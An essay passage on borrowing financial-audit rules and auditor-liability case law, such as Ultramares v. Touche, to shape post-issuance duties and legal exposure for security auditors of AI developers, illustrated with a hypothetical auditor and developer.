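Auditors don't normally have to keep watching a company after they sign their report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2905*, which covers company accounts, an auditor has no duty to make further inquiries unless new information emerges that may affect the report. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, an attestation rule in force until the end of 2016, likewise did not require the practitioner to stay informed about later events.

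The duty depends on when the new fact arose. Suppose Brackwell hears in November that an engineer copied weights to a laptop in March without leaving an entry in the log. This was already true when Brackwell signed. If Brackwell followed AS 2905, it would have to

1. find out whether the information was reliable, with Larkfield's help;
2. decide whether it would have changed the opinion, and whether anyone who still relied on the letter would care;
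3. if so, ask Larkfield to tell those readers, and check that it did;
4. if Larkfield refused, inform every member of its board, then tell Larkfield, the relevant regulators and any readers it knew of that they should no longer rely on the letter.

In such a notice, the auditor describes the new information and its effect as precisely as possible, but in no more detail than necessary, and does not comment on anyone's motives. If the client won't cooperate with the investigation, the auditor can say only that it has received information which, if true, means nobody should rely on the report. Both rules suit security because the auditor can follow either one without revealing how the engineer bypassed the log.

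Larkfield couldn't avoid an investigation by dismissing Brackwell. PCAOB's *AI 22* gives an auditor who has resigned or been discharged the same duty to investigate as one who is still engaged.

If the engineer had copied the weights in November instead, Brackwell would have no duty to withdraw an opinion that covered January to June. But a customer would hardly care when the theft happened. The contract should therefore make Larkfield report any theft to Brackwell for as long as the letter is current, and let Brackwell suspend the letter.

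Auditors must also act when their own work turns out to be inadequate. Suppose Brackwell realises that it compared the export log with network records from the wrong month. Larkfield's defences may be fine, but Brackwell lacked the evidence for its opinion. PCAOB's *Responding to Engagement Deficiencies After the Issuance of an Examination Report*, which covers examinations of brokers' compliance reports, requires the auditor to address the deficiency unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. It matches PCAOB's *AS 2901* for company accounts, which is among the revised rules that take effect on 15 December 2026.

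None of these rules binds a security assessor of AI developers, so Brackwell and Larkfield would have to write similar duties into their contract. They would also need a way to reach readers they can't identify. Financial auditors can notify the SEC, but the simplest solution for Larkfield is a permanent web page, controlled by Brackwell, that shows whether the letter is current, under review or withdrawn.

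### Who may rely on the letter and sue over it

Courts have long hesitated to let every reader of an audit opinion sue the auditor. In the leading American case, Touche, Niven & Co. audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. In 1924 the auditors certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of more than $1 million, and supplied 32 numbered copies, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the books, and the auditors had included them without proper checks. A finance company, Ultramares, lent Stern money after seeing one of the copies. When Stern went bankrupt, Ultramares sued the auditors, and a jury awarded it about $188,000 for negligence.

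In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that a jury could find the audit negligent but threw out the award. He feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to liability "for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In an earlier case, public weighers had certified the weight of some beans for a buyer, who overpaid as a result. That buyer could recover the money because the weighers knew in advance who would rely on the certificate. A letter that Brackwell wrote for one bank would resemble the bean certificate, whereas a letter on Larkfield's website is closer to the 32 copies in *Ultramares*.

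Cardozo left auditors open to claims of fraud, including from strangers. An opinion is fraudulent if the auditor has no genuine belief in it, and gross negligence can be evidence of that. The auditors had also certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books. If that was false, they were liable whether or not they believed it. The court ordered a new trial on fraud.

The auditors replied that they had tested a normal sample of about 200 invoices, but they didn't claim it included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. Cardozo thought sampling was probably enough for ordinary entries but not for one that should have aroused suspicion. Similarly, Brackwell could defend testing the accounts of 40 former employees, but it couldn't defend ignoring an unexplained gap in the export log.

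Later courts have set different limits on who can sue a careless auditor. New York courts now ask whether the auditor knew that a particular party would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and did something that showed this. Massachusetts's highest court also refused to protect every foreseeable reader, in an opinion reproduced in *B. Economic Harm* on Harvard's website. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court let only clients sue for ordinary negligence, but let others sue over negligent misstatements if the auditor had intended to influence their transaction.

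Third parties brought about a quarter of the audit claims in an AICPA insurance programme, Journal of Accountancy reported in 2015. SOC 2 auditors reduce the risk of such claims by restricting who may rely on their reports. Restricting a public letter in the same way would defeat its purpose, but Brackwell could sign separate agreements with large customers that wanted the right to sue for negligence, and everyone else could still sue for fraud.

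Broad liability would give Brackwell a reason to be careful, but it could also drive Brackwell out of the market. Suppose Brackwell charges $500,000, a theft could cost Larkfield's customers $1 billion, and Brackwell has a 0.1% chance of having to pay for it all. Its expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee. A cap of $5 million would reduce that to $5,000, which is affordable but gives Brackwell much less reason to spend another month checking the logs. A cap of $100 million would make the expected cost $100,000, which is enough to encourage care, though Brackwell would need insurance.

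The developer could also sue the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest clients, or fear being sued over an honest opinion that hurts a company's sales. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as that protection doesn't leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm.

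Liability also affects the wording. After *Ultramares*, a lawyer might advise Brackwell to delete "We checked all 2,000 logged exports", because it is a statement of fact and Brackwell could be liable if it was wrong. "We performed the procedures we considered necessary" is much safer but gives a customer almost no information. If every letter had to use the specimen's headings, Brackwell couldn't drop the line about its work without leaving a visible blank. The rules would also have to require numbers and named records under that heading, or Brackwell could fill it with the safer sentence.
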